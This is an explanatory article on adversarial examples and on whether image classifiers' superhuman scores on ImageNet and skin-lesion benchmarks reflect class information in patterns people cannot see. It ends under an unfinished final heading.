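# Superhuman image classification and class information in patterns people cannot see

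## What the claim is and the terms it needs

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "panda" or "school bus". Artificial neural networks now make fewer errors than people on some tests of this task. Yet a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can switch a network's answer from the right category to an absurd one. Many researchers considered this simply a defect. Others have argued since about 2018 that at least some of these changes work because they contain real evidence about the category, in patterns people cannot see.

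### Classifiers, labels and accuracy

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. An image classifier is a program that turns those numbers into a label, chosen from a list of categories called classes. Most classifiers compute a probability for every class and give the most probable one as the answer. Researchers call that class's probability the classifier's confidence, though it can be very high even when the answer is wrong. A neural network does this computation in a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little, using a large collection of labelled images, so that the network's answers match the labels more often.

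The labels come from outside the network. Usually a person looked at the picture and wrote down what it showed, though in medicine the label may come from a biopsy. The source matters when comparing a network with people, because if the labels are human judgements, the test counts every disagreement with them as an error.

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images not used in training. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, the chance level is 10%. A score of 50% there would be much lower than a person's, but it would still show that the classifier had learned a good deal about the classes.

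### The panda and how to compute a perturbation

The best-known example of the weakness is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took an image that a network called GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person. The network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of the figure reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

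A perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, computed to alter a network's answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In the panda example, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed a perturbation that would raise the network's error on the label "panda". Retellings often omit that they did not aim for "gibbon". Other perturbations are computed to produce a wrong class chosen in advance, called the target class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered randomly chosen photographs until a network classified every one as an ostrich, typically changing a pixel value by less than two units on the scale from 0 to 255.

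*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes how to alter an image so that a network gives a target class a higher probability. Adding a little red to a single pixel shifts the network's probabilities slightly. Because all the network's weights are known, a program can calculate, for every pixel value at once, whether raising or lowering it would make the target class more probable. The program moves each value a small step in that direction, then recalculates the directions for the altered image and steps again, although the panda needed only one step. After each step, any value that has moved too far from the original is set back to a fixed limit, as *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) describes.

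Researchers write the limit as a fraction of the pixel range. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 units, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up between 112 and 128. A limit of 4/255 allows half as much. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the source of much current practice, altered CIFAR-10 images in seven steps of 2 units, within a total limit of 8. The 8/255 limit later became the usual setting for CIFAR-10 in RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their resistance to perturbations.

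The limit controls the size of a change, which is not quite the same as its visibility. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be imperceptible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detection software almost perfectly identifies images altered by the ranking's standard method at 8/255.

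A perturbation's effect on a network depends on its direction, not just its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared computed perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. A network still classified about half the digits correctly when the noise was heavy enough to make them hardly readable, but computed perturbations roughly one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. The dispute is over what the direction of the computed perturbations corresponds to in the world.

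### Transfer, adversarial training and two kinds of feature

An early finding, called transfer, made the dispute possible. A perturbation computed for one network often causes errors in another that was trained separately, sometimes with a different design or on different images. Transfer is partial. When Szegedy and colleagues swapped perturbed digits between two small networks of similar design, the error rates were 20.3% in one direction and 6.6% in the other, while stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. They also found transfer between networks trained on two halves of the digit set that shared no images. So what a perturbation exploits cannot be only an accident of one network's training.

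*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* takes transfer as a hint that perturbations may carry information about the target class. Transfer does not prove this, because networks with similar designs, trained in similar ways on similar pictures, could also share the same faults.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) developed the hint into a theory. It defines a feature as any quantity that one can compute from an image, whether or not people have a word for it. How furry an animal looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of faint differences between neighbouring pixels. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label in ordinary images. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label under any perturbation within the limit, and non-robust if such a perturbation can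 remove or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it match the labels, robust or not. On this account, perturbations transfer because separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features.

Adversarial training perturbs images during training and keeps their correct labels, so a feature that a small perturbation can reverse no longer helps the network predict those labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a digit-classification network's error on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

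Robustness concerns how a small change to the pixels can affect a measured quantity. Whether people can make sense of the pattern is a separate question, although writers on the subject often treat "non-robust" as if it meant "meaningless to people". The two properties don't always go together. For example, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that even an adversarially trained network gave confident answers on scraps of images in which people could make out nothing.

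### The argument in four steps

The superhuman scores and the perturbations might seem to have little to do with each other. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects them. He is a philosopher, and he asks whether the features that make networks vulnerable could also explain why deep learning outdoes people at tasks such as predicting how proteins fold. Applied to images, the reasoning runs like this:

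1. Networks make fewer errors than people on some image tasks.
2. So the images hold information about their classes that people do not use.
3. So the fact that a pattern means nothing to people does not show that it is uninformative.
4. So some perturbations may work by writing real information about the target class into the image.

The premise about errors is empirical, and most of the evidence for it comes from contests on ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection) and on skin lesions. Results on CIFAR-10 show how hard it is to test. One of the networks that Carter and colleagues trained scored 95.2%, against a human figure of roughly 94%. The human figure comes from a 2011 write-up of one exercise in sorting the images by hand, which is weak evidence for a lead of about one point.

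Even if the network's lead over people is real, that does not show that it uses patterns people cannot see. It may make better use of visible evidence. Two birdwatchers can see the same legs and wings on a blurred gull, but only one can name the species, because she knows which leg colour goes with which wing pattern. A network may have a similar advantage because it has been trained on far more labelled examples than any person has seen and weighs evidence consistently, while people get tired and forget that a rare class is on the list. "Information that people do not use" covers both visible evidence and patterns people cannot see, and an accuracy score does not distinguish between them.

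Separating them requires removing the visible evidence and seeing what is left. Carter and colleagues did something close to this by masking pixels in full CIFAR-10 images one after another, always keeping those that mattered most to a trained network's answer, until 5% remained (about 50 pixels per image). They left the remaining pixels unaltered. Four people classified a sample of these fragments with 19.2% accuracy, not far above chance. Networks trained from scratch on fragments alone correctly classified between 92% and 95% of fragments from new images.

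This enormous gap probably overstates how much those 50 pixels reveal. A network with access to the whole image chose which pixels to keep, so the choice itself may encode that network's answer, and a new network could learn to decode it. The people also had no training on fragments. A control in the same study avoids the selection problem. Networks trained on 5% of pixels picked at random reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times chance. Nobody tested people on the random fragments, so there is no human score for comparison. Still, people seem unlikely to find 50 random pixels much easier to classify than 50 selected ones, so the random fragments do seem to contain some information that people fail to use.

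One example is enough to show that a pattern can be informative even when people see nothing in it. Buckner gives the example of birds with an extra type of colour receptor. Plumage that looks drab to a person can have strong contrasts for such a bird, and those contrasts may matter in courtship.

A program, however, computes perturbations from a network's weights and not from the animals or objects in the target class. The existence of informative patterns that people cannot see does not show that perturbations consist of them, because a network might respond to a perturbation for other reasons. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "blind spots", and Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on natural images and collapses elsewhere. On that view, a perturbation that makes a network classify an image as "ostrich" might contain no information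 about ostriches.

This step therefore needs its own evidence. Ilyas and colleagues tried to provide it by training new networks on perturbed images labeled with their target classes. Those networks classified ordinary images far better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues claim only that non-robust features are one source of perturbations and allow for others, which is why the last step includes the word "some". They also conclude that, if that step holds, no explanation of a network's answers can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to a person as long as the network relies on such features.

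### Three questions about a pattern

Much of the disagreement comes from running together different things that "informative" might mean. Of any pattern, visible or not, one can ask:

- Does it predict the class in ordinary images, meaning new images from the same source as the training set?
- Does it still predict the class when the data change, for instance with another camera or another hospital?
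- Is it connected to what makes something a member of the class?

The answers can differ widely, as in a case that Carter and colleagues cite. A skin cancer classifier that did well on its test images was relying on rulers. Dermatologists had laid a ruler beside a lesion when they already suspected cancer, so a ruler predicted the label within that collection. It would predict nothing in a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler, and rulers have nothing to do with whether a growth is malignant. A pattern that predicts the label in one dataset because of how somebody collected the data is called a shortcut. People could see the ruler in the images, so knowing whether a pattern is visible doesn't answer any of the three questions.

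Other patterns fall in between. Water around the hull predicts "ship" in almost any collection of photographs, and would still do so after most changes of camera or country, but a ship doesn't stop being a ship when it is in dry dock with no water around it. Contrasts in a bird's plumage that people cannot see could be more closely tied to the class than the water is, because they are part of the bird itself.

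Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Test accuracy answers only the question about ordinary images. Finding out whether a pattern survives a distribution shift, a difference between the images a network trained on and those it meets in use, requires images from elsewhere. The question about class membership is harder because it requires knowledge about ostriches or tumours that accuracy scores don't contain. Buckner adds that a predictive pattern may be an artefact, something that the method of observation produces. Lens flare, for example, is good evidence of a bright light nearby, but it is produced by the camera lens and isn't part of the scene.

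## People against networks on ImageNet

The idea that networks make fewer errors than people on some image tasks became famous in 2015, when two research groups reported error rates on ImageNet slightly below 5.1%, which they gave as the human error rate. That figure came from one person, who had labelled 1,500 pictures and made fewer errors than the best network of 2014.

### The task and the score

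ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million web photographs sorted by noun. A yearly contest used a fixed part of it, with roughly 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, 50,000 validation images for checking progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. The classes include everyday things such as "desk" and "teapot", oddities such as "space bar", and about 120 breeds of dog. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows objects from several classes.

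Partly for that reason, the organisers ranked entries by top-5 error. A classifier gives five guesses per image and makes an error only if the label is not among them. If a picture labelled "desk" also shows a laptop and a coffee mug, the classifier can name all three without penalty. Random guessing would still fail on 99.5% of images. The stricter top-1 score allows only one guess.

Allowing five guesses can also make a hard question trivial. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that ImageNet's list of classes includes five kinds of turtle, so a classifier that can recognise a turtle can guess all five and be sure to include the right one.

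### One annotator against GoogLeNet

The human figure comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015). They found the task extremely hard for an untrained person, mainly because nobody can remember all 1,000 classes. So they built a web page that showed each test image next to the full list, with similar classes grouped together and 13 example photographs under each name. Two annotators practised on validation images before moving to the test set. They averaged about a minute per image, though images of dogs, birds or monkeys could take several minutes.

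The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the network that mistook the panda for a gibbon and the winner of the 2014 contest, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. So the better annotator beat the network in the paper that the "human-level" figure comes from. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large in the annotator's favour would occur by chance about once in 45 tries.

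The second annotator practised on only 100 images and labelled 258. This annotator's error rate was 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same images, and nearly half of the mistakes came from not noticing that the right class was in the list. Two people are too few to separate the effects of practice and talent, but "human performance" on this test clearly depends a great deal on who takes it.

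Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images. Of these, 30 were mislabelled by at least one annotator, but only 5 by both. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore estimated the error of an "optimistic" human, who is right whenever either annotator is right, at 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This comparison favours people, since the two annotators had up to ten guesses between them. Still, on 25 of the 30 images, one annotator could find by looking what the other had missed.

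Claims that networks had surpassed people followed within months. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, combined six networks and reached a top-5 error of 4.94% on the test set. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reached 4.8%, also with six networks. Both groups compared their error rates with the first annotator's.

The margin was about two images, since an error of 5.1% on 1,500 images is 76 mistakes and 4.94% would be 74. With so few images, chance could move the human figure by about a percentage point either way. The 2015 results therefore put networks level with one well-practised person but don't establish a lead. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

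### What each side got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the mistakes on the 1,500 images by hand. The annotator made 76 and GoogLeNet made 102, and both misclassified 30 of the same images.

They attributed 28 of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions between similar animals, especially dog breeds, even when the animal was in clear view. GoogLeNet made only 7 errors of this kind. Another 18 human errors came from not knowing that the class was on the list, though it was usually an obvious fit once someone pointed it out. Four more happened because 13 example photographs of a class did not show how much it could vary. If all the examples of a kelpie have black coats, a person may wrongly rule out a brown one.

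Pictures with several listed objects accounted for 12 of the person's errors and 24 of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet also missed 22 small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand. Another 13 of its errors were due to colour filters of the sort people put on holiday photographs, and 6 were due to objects shown as drawings, statues or plush toys. The organisers attributed none of the person's errors to these last three causes.

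About two thirds of the human errors (50 of 76) were failures of knowledge or memory. The features that separate a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier are visible to anyone who has learned where to look. The 18 errors caused by forgotten classes alone amount to 1.2% of the images, several times the margin by which the 2015 networks "surpassed" the annotator. As with the birdwatchers, a lead that comes from such errors gives little reason to think that the networks were using patterns people cannot see.

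The breakdown doesn't rule that out either, because it explains why the person failed, not how the network succeeded. GoogLeNet was right and the annotator wrong on 46 images, and nobody checked which parts of those images the network relied on. It might have told terriers apart by their ears, or by a faint regularity in the fur that even breeders haven't noticed. One way to learn more is to give people the knowledge they lacked and measure how much of the gap remains.

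### Five trained people and a second test set

Shankar and colleagues did more or less this, in a project that took over a year. They also replaced the scoring with multi-label accuracy, under which a classifier makes one guess per image and is right if the guess matches any of the image's correct labels. To determine those labels, three of them reviewed every distinct top guess that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 images, some 180,000 guesses in all, and marked each as right or wrong. Top-1 scores understated the networks' multi-label accuracy by a median of 8.9 percentage points, and top-5 scores overstated it by 7.4.

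Five of the paper's authors then trained for the test. They practised on dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups with immediate feedback, wrote a guide to 431 classes, and got help from an experienced dog-show judge. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example images per class, compared with 13 for the 2015 annotators. Each person labelled 2,000 images, half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible.

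The best network in the comparison was FixResNeXt, trained on a billion Instagram images. ResNet-50 is a standard older design. The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent, first on all classes and then on the 590 classes of inanimate objects.

| | All, original | All, V2 | Objects, original | Objects, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| FixResNeXt | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
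| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Scores on the original images were close, with three people above the best network and two below it. The best labeller's lead was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037). All five people beat the best network on objects and on ImageNetV2, where the network's score fell by almost six points while every person stayed within one point of their earlier score.

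The networks were better than the human labellers at identifying dogs. The published percentages imply that, of the roughly 118 dog pictures in the original half of the test, FixResNeXt missed about 10 and the labellers missed between 15 and 30 each. Of the ten images in the whole test that all five labellers got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 that all 72 networks got wrong, 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

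There are two reasons to discount the human scores a little. First, the labellers were the researchers, and they helped decide which answers counted as correct, so a misunderstanding they all shared would not have been marked as an error. They tried to limit this by hiding the source of each guess in the final review. Second, three of them had seen the test images during the earlier annotation, though they then avoided the data for six months. Labellers D and E had not seen the images before, and both beat the best network on both sets.

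Training removed most of the human deficit. The rest was concentrated in dogs and other animals, and Shankar and colleagues expected longer training to raise human accuracy further. The ImageNetV2 result is a bigger problem for reading a high ImageNet score as superior vision, because part of what the networks had learned worked on the original images but failed on new photographs gathered in nearly the same way. We cannot tell from this experiment whether that part consisted of patterns people cannot see or of something more ordinary.

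### Current models and corrected labels

Networks have improved since 2020, but their scores have become harder to interpret because many of the labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

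They then scored ten models against the old and the new labels, leaving out the images with no valid class. These are top-1 scores, so they can't be compared with the 5.1% from 2015. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's classes, came first with 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. The largest version of SigLIP 2, which was trained on pictures paired with text, scored 86.7% and 89.0%. General-purpose chat models did worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 scored 69.5% and 74.9%. Some of that gap may be due to the method, which used a separate text encoder to match the models' answers to class names. Volkov and colleagues did not test people, so there is no current human score on these labels.

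EVA-02's score of 91.3% on the old labels must come partly from agreeing with labels that are wrong. The old label names something present in 43,964 of the 48,114 images with a valid class, or 91.4%. A classifier that only named things that were present could not score higher than that on the old labels, and in practice would score lower, because in pictures with several objects it would have to guess which object was labelled. EVA-02 nearly reaches this limit even though it also makes many ordinary mistakes. On the other 4,150 images, it named something the auditors had found in the picture about a third of the time, and the published totals imply that on at least another third it gave the label they had rejected.

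Some of this is probably honest confusion. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, and the auditors could identify it only by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. But a network trained on a million labels from the same process can also learn the labellers' habits. Either way, a classifier can raise its score on this test by repeating human errors, which is not evidence of superhuman vision.

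Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 validation images that all 66 ImageNet-trained networks in his main comparison got wrong at top-1. Of those with a clear verdict in the new annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several listed objects. Only 11% were hard in the expected sense, with a correct label and a single object. The errors that strong classifiers still make on ImageNet are thus largely due to flaws in the benchmark.

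How much accuracy can still improve depends on how many labels are wrong, and estimates differ. Guo compared the new annotation with an earlier relabelling from 2020, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. The share of wrong labels was 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other. Russakovsky and colleagues had found just 5 wrong labels in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%. Much of that difference probably reflects how carefully people checked, because someone who is not a snake specialist would accept the label in the sidewinder example after a quick look. Top-5 scoring also hid the problem, since an annotator torn between two vipers could list both.

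The auditors can also be wrong. The seven annotators who worked for Volkov and colleagues were not specialists in most of what they labelled, and they could see models' suggestions as they worked. In an earlier case study by members of the same group, annotators reviewed difficult images on which the answers of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had differed from theirs, and they accepted the model's answer, wholly or in part, about half the time. People and networks jointly produced the best ImageNet labels now available, which makes those labels an odd standard for comparing the two.

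### What "superhuman" can mean when people wrote the labels

ImageNet's makers collected candidate pictures by typing class names into search engines. They showed paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each picture with a definition of the class and asked whether the picture contained an example of it. A picture entered the collection, labeled with the class searched for, only if a convincing majority said yes.

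A network can beat an individual at predicting labels set by majority vote. The majority may well be more reliable than any one voter, and a network trained on its verdicts could acquire that reliability. But every disagreement with the majority counts as an error, so a network that classified images better than the majority could not score higher for it.

The voting also affected which images are in the test. If people couldn't see the evidence for a class in a photograph, most workers would have had no reason to approve it, so it would tend to be left out. The remaining images are mostly ones that someone with the right knowledge can classify from visible evidence. Networks may also use invisible patterns in these images, but comparing their scores with people's is a poor way to find out, because a high score doesn't require those patterns.

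Dog breeds are a partial exception. Shankar and colleagues consider those labels unusually good because they derive from captions on the photo-sharing site Flickr, often written by the dog's owner. An owner may know the breed from a pedigree even when a person couldn't tell it from a similar breed, or from a mongrel, in the photograph. The networks also kept their lead over trained people on dogs, so if ImageNet scores contain any sign of class information that people cannot see, it is probably in the dog breeds. None of these studies tested whether a panel of breeders could match the networks there. A cleaner comparison needs labels that come from something other than looking at the picture, such as a biopsy result showing whether a mole is cancerous.

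## People against networks on skin lesions

Skin cancer makes that comparison possible. When a doctor removes a suspicious mole, a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope, and the finding can be used to label a photograph of the mole taken beforehand. In 2018 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which keeps the largest public archive of such photographs, held a contest for diagnostic algorithms. Most of the test images were labelled this way. That August and September, 511 people, nearly all of them doctors, tried to diagnose the same images.

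### One picture and seven possible diagnoses

Doctors had taken the photographs through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that suppresses reflections from the skin to reveal structures below the surface. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) reported that experts diagnose melanoma with about 71% accuracy with the naked eye and 90% with a dermatoscope.

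Every image showed a pigmented lesion, and the task was to choose one of seven diagnoses. Three were malignant:

- melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer
- basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads but destroys the tissue around it
- actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, two early growths that can turn into invasive cancer and that counted as one diagnosis

The four benign diagnoses were ordinary moles, benign keratoses (such as sun spots and "senile warts"), dermatofibromas (small scar-like growths) and blood vessel lesions.

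*Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019) reported the results for 139 algorithms from 77 machine-learning labs and for human readers from 63 countries. The labs had received 10,015 labelled training images in advance. The readers included 283 board-certified dermatologists, 118 dermatologists in training and 83 general practitioners. According to *What is AI?*, a review for dermatologists, the organisers recruited them from the World Dermoscopy Congress, so these readers probably knew the dermatoscope better than most doctors do. Each reader diagnosed batches of 30 images drawn at random from a test set of 1,511. Someone guessing at random among the seven diagnoses would get about four of the 30 right.

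| | Mean correct out of 30 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All readers | 17.91 | 60% |
| All algorithms | 19.92 | 66% |
| 27 experts with more than ten years' experience | 18.78 | 63% |
| Best three algorithms, against those experts | 25.43 | 85% |

The best three algorithms beat the experts by 6.65 images per batch, a lead far too large to be luck (95% confidence interval 6.06 to 7.25). But this compares machines chosen for their scores with people chosen for their years in practice. The average algorithm beat the experts by only 0.79 images, as Fryman (2019) reports in *Physicians Versus Machine-Learning Algorithms in Classifying Pigmented Skin Lesions*. Philipp Tschandl, the study's first author, said that two thirds of the machines had done better than the humans.

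Fryman adds that the gap between people and machines was widest in random and mostly benign batches, and narrowest in malignant ones. One possible reason is that a doctor who has learned never to miss a cancer may call a doubtful mole a melanoma, which is sensible in a clinic but counts as an error in this test if the mole is benign. If so, part of the machines' lead reflects how people choose an answer when unsure, more than what they can see.

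### Where the correct diagnoses came from

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) used the same test set in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* and reported where its labels came from. Pathologists had examined the tissue in 786 cases (52%). Another 458 lesions (30%) counted as benign because they had not changed in more than a year and a half of repeated photographs. Experts labelled 260 (17%) by consensus, all of them common, straightforward lesions that had not been cut out. The remaining seven labels came from confocal microscopy, which shows living skin in nearly cellular detail.

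The rules for labeling the training images were stricter than these shares suggest. According to *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018), only moles could be labeled from follow-up, and expert agreement counted only if two dermatologists independently gave the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. Every cancer label in the training set therefore came from a tissue diagnosis.

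Testing against tissue results gives "superhuman" a clearer meaning than it has on ImageNet. Suppose every dermatologist who looks at a picture calls the lesion a harmless mole, and the pathologist then finds a melanoma. A network that answered "melanoma" would be right. A network trained on tissue results can also learn any pattern that links the picture to the tissue result, including one that no dermatologist has noticed.

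Human judgement of the pictures still had some influence on the labels. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler compared each training image with its pathology report. If the diagnosis looked implausible, they checked for a mixed-up sample and re-examined the slide where necessary. This catches only the errors that look wrong to a person. Both the training and the test set also leave out lesions with ambiguous tissue reports, which may well have been among the hardest. In routine practice, pathologists also usually know what the dermatologist suspected, as Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) note in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*.

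The 260 labels from expert agreement have the same weakness as ImageNet's, but specialists could name these lesions on sight, so these cases probably helped the human readers more than they hurt them.

### Images from other clinics

Most of the test images came from the two places that had supplied the training images: 928 from the Medical University of Vienna and 267 from a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The other 316 came from centres in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina that had supplied none. On images from the familiar sources, the experts did worse than the best three algorithms by 11.4%. On images from the new centres, they did worse by only 3.6%, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 6.3%. (These percentages must rest on a different calculation from the batch scores, where the experts' deficit comes to 22%, so they are comparable only with each other.)

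The machines' lead thus shrank by about two thirds on pictures from new centres. The natural explanation is that the algorithms had learned patterns peculiar to Vienna and Queensland. The university's press release, which Medical Xpress published as *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of skin lesions is superior to humans* (2019), supports this by describing the machines as significantly less accurate on lesions from those new centres.

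The organisers' own report, *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019), complicates that explanation. The organisers scored the entries by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers over the seven diagnoses so that a rare disease counts as much as a common mole. Most entries did worse on pictures from the new centres, but the top three improved, from 87.5% each on the familiar sources to 92.5%, 91.1% and 89.4% on the new ones. Their plain accuracy rose too. If these were the same three algorithms that faced the experts, their lead shrank because the experts improved even more, perhaps because the new centres had sent easier pictures. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the best networks rely on fragile patterns, though the rest may well do so.

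The following year's contest was harder. Combalia and colleagues provided 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona and tested the algorithms on 8,238 others. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which were closer to what doctors see in practice. The Barcelona test also included diseases that were missing from the training set. The drop cannot be due simply to an unfamiliar clinic, because some of the training images also came from Barcelona.

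People clearly did better than the algorithms in only one category, diseases missing from the training set, which included scars, eczema and psoriasis. The algorithms were supposed to label these images as fitting none of the diagnoses they had been trained on. The 18 dermatologists got 26% of these cases right and the algorithms 6%. The 25 best algorithms classified 47% of them as malignant, most often as basal cell carcinoma, which is pink like many of these lesions. On diseases from the training set, the best three algorithms did much better than people, with 91% against 70% on basal cell carcinoma, 76% against 56% on moles, and 83% against 43% on actinic keratosis. But the best individual dermatologists were better than these three algorithms at telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

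### What the readers were not given

In the 2018 contest, the readers judged each lesion from a single picture. Tschandl, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Performance of Machine-Learning Classifiers in the Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, pointed out that doctors normally examine the whole patient. They also consider the patient's age and risk, and how long the lesion has been there. The patient's other moles show what is normal for that person's skin. A doctor can also touch the lesion, which helps identify actinic keratosis because its surface is often scaly.

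The contest was a fair test of reading pictures, but it did not measure how well dermatologists diagnose patients. Attempts to measure the difference between the two have given mixed results. In *Man against machine* (2018), Haenssle and colleagues showed 58 dermatologists 100 images, first alone and then with clinical information and further photographs. According to *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, a review, the dermatologists' sensitivity (the share of melanomas they caught) rose from 86.6% to 88.9% with the extra material, a change small enough to be chance. Their specificity (the share of harmless lesions they recognised as harmless) rose from 71.3% to 75.7%, but the network's was still higher.

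The gap was much larger in *Assessment of deep neural networks* (2020), and it favoured the doctors. Those who had treated the patients named the exact disease correctly in 65.4% of cases, averaged over the diseases, against 42.6% for the algorithm. In a separate test, 44 dermatologists working from images recognised malignancy about as well as the algorithm. Seeing the patients in person probably explains some of the treating doctors' advantage, but comparing the two tests cannot show how much, because naming one disease out of dozens is a different task from recognising malignancy.

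The picture may already contain some of the missing information. In the 2019 contest, giving the algorithms the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body raised their mean accuracy from 50% to 56%. Combalia and colleagues attribute this small effect to the sparse data, and suggest that an algorithm might be able to estimate age from sun damage in the surrounding skin.

### Patients in clinics, and darker skin

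A prospective study records the diagnoses that doctors and algorithms make as patients arrive, instead of testing them on a curated archive. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found 11 such studies of melanoma published by July 2025, with more than 2,500 participants in total, and concluded that algorithms and dermatologists performed comparably. Pooled across studies, the dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.3%, but their sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 41.8% to 96.6%.

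So the large lead of 2018 has not clearly reappeared in clinics, but the evidence is thin. Only five of the studies measured algorithms working alone, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. In nine of the 11, researchers had preselected the lesions, for instance by including only those that already looked suspicious. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, accepted only patients who had already agreed to a biopsy to rule out melanoma. Such a study cannot measure how an algorithm handles the many harmless spots that a doctor would dismiss at a glance.

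These trials also don't cover the newest models. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) describes a much more recent system, but its reader study drew on the same 1,511 images as the 2018 contest.

Results also depend on the kind of picture. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022) tested an app that works from ordinary close-up photographs. The app's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion, was between 62% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's dermatologists correctly classified 92.7% of the harmless lesions.

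Very little of this evidence concerns dark skin. Dermatologists divide skin into six types, from type I, which always burns in the sun, to type VI, the darkest. The Vienna patients in the 2018 test set were mainly of types I to III and the Queensland patients of types I or II. The 2019 test images carry no skin-tone labels, so the published results cannot be broken down by skin colour. *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment* (2024), a systematic review, describes one study that tested an app on patients of colour in clinics. The app covered 40 types of skin lesion and was right 75.1% of the time, close to the 76.9% it had achieved on stored images. These figures include no comparison with dermatologists, so we cannot tell from them whether networks outperform people on darker skin.

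### What the networks might have used

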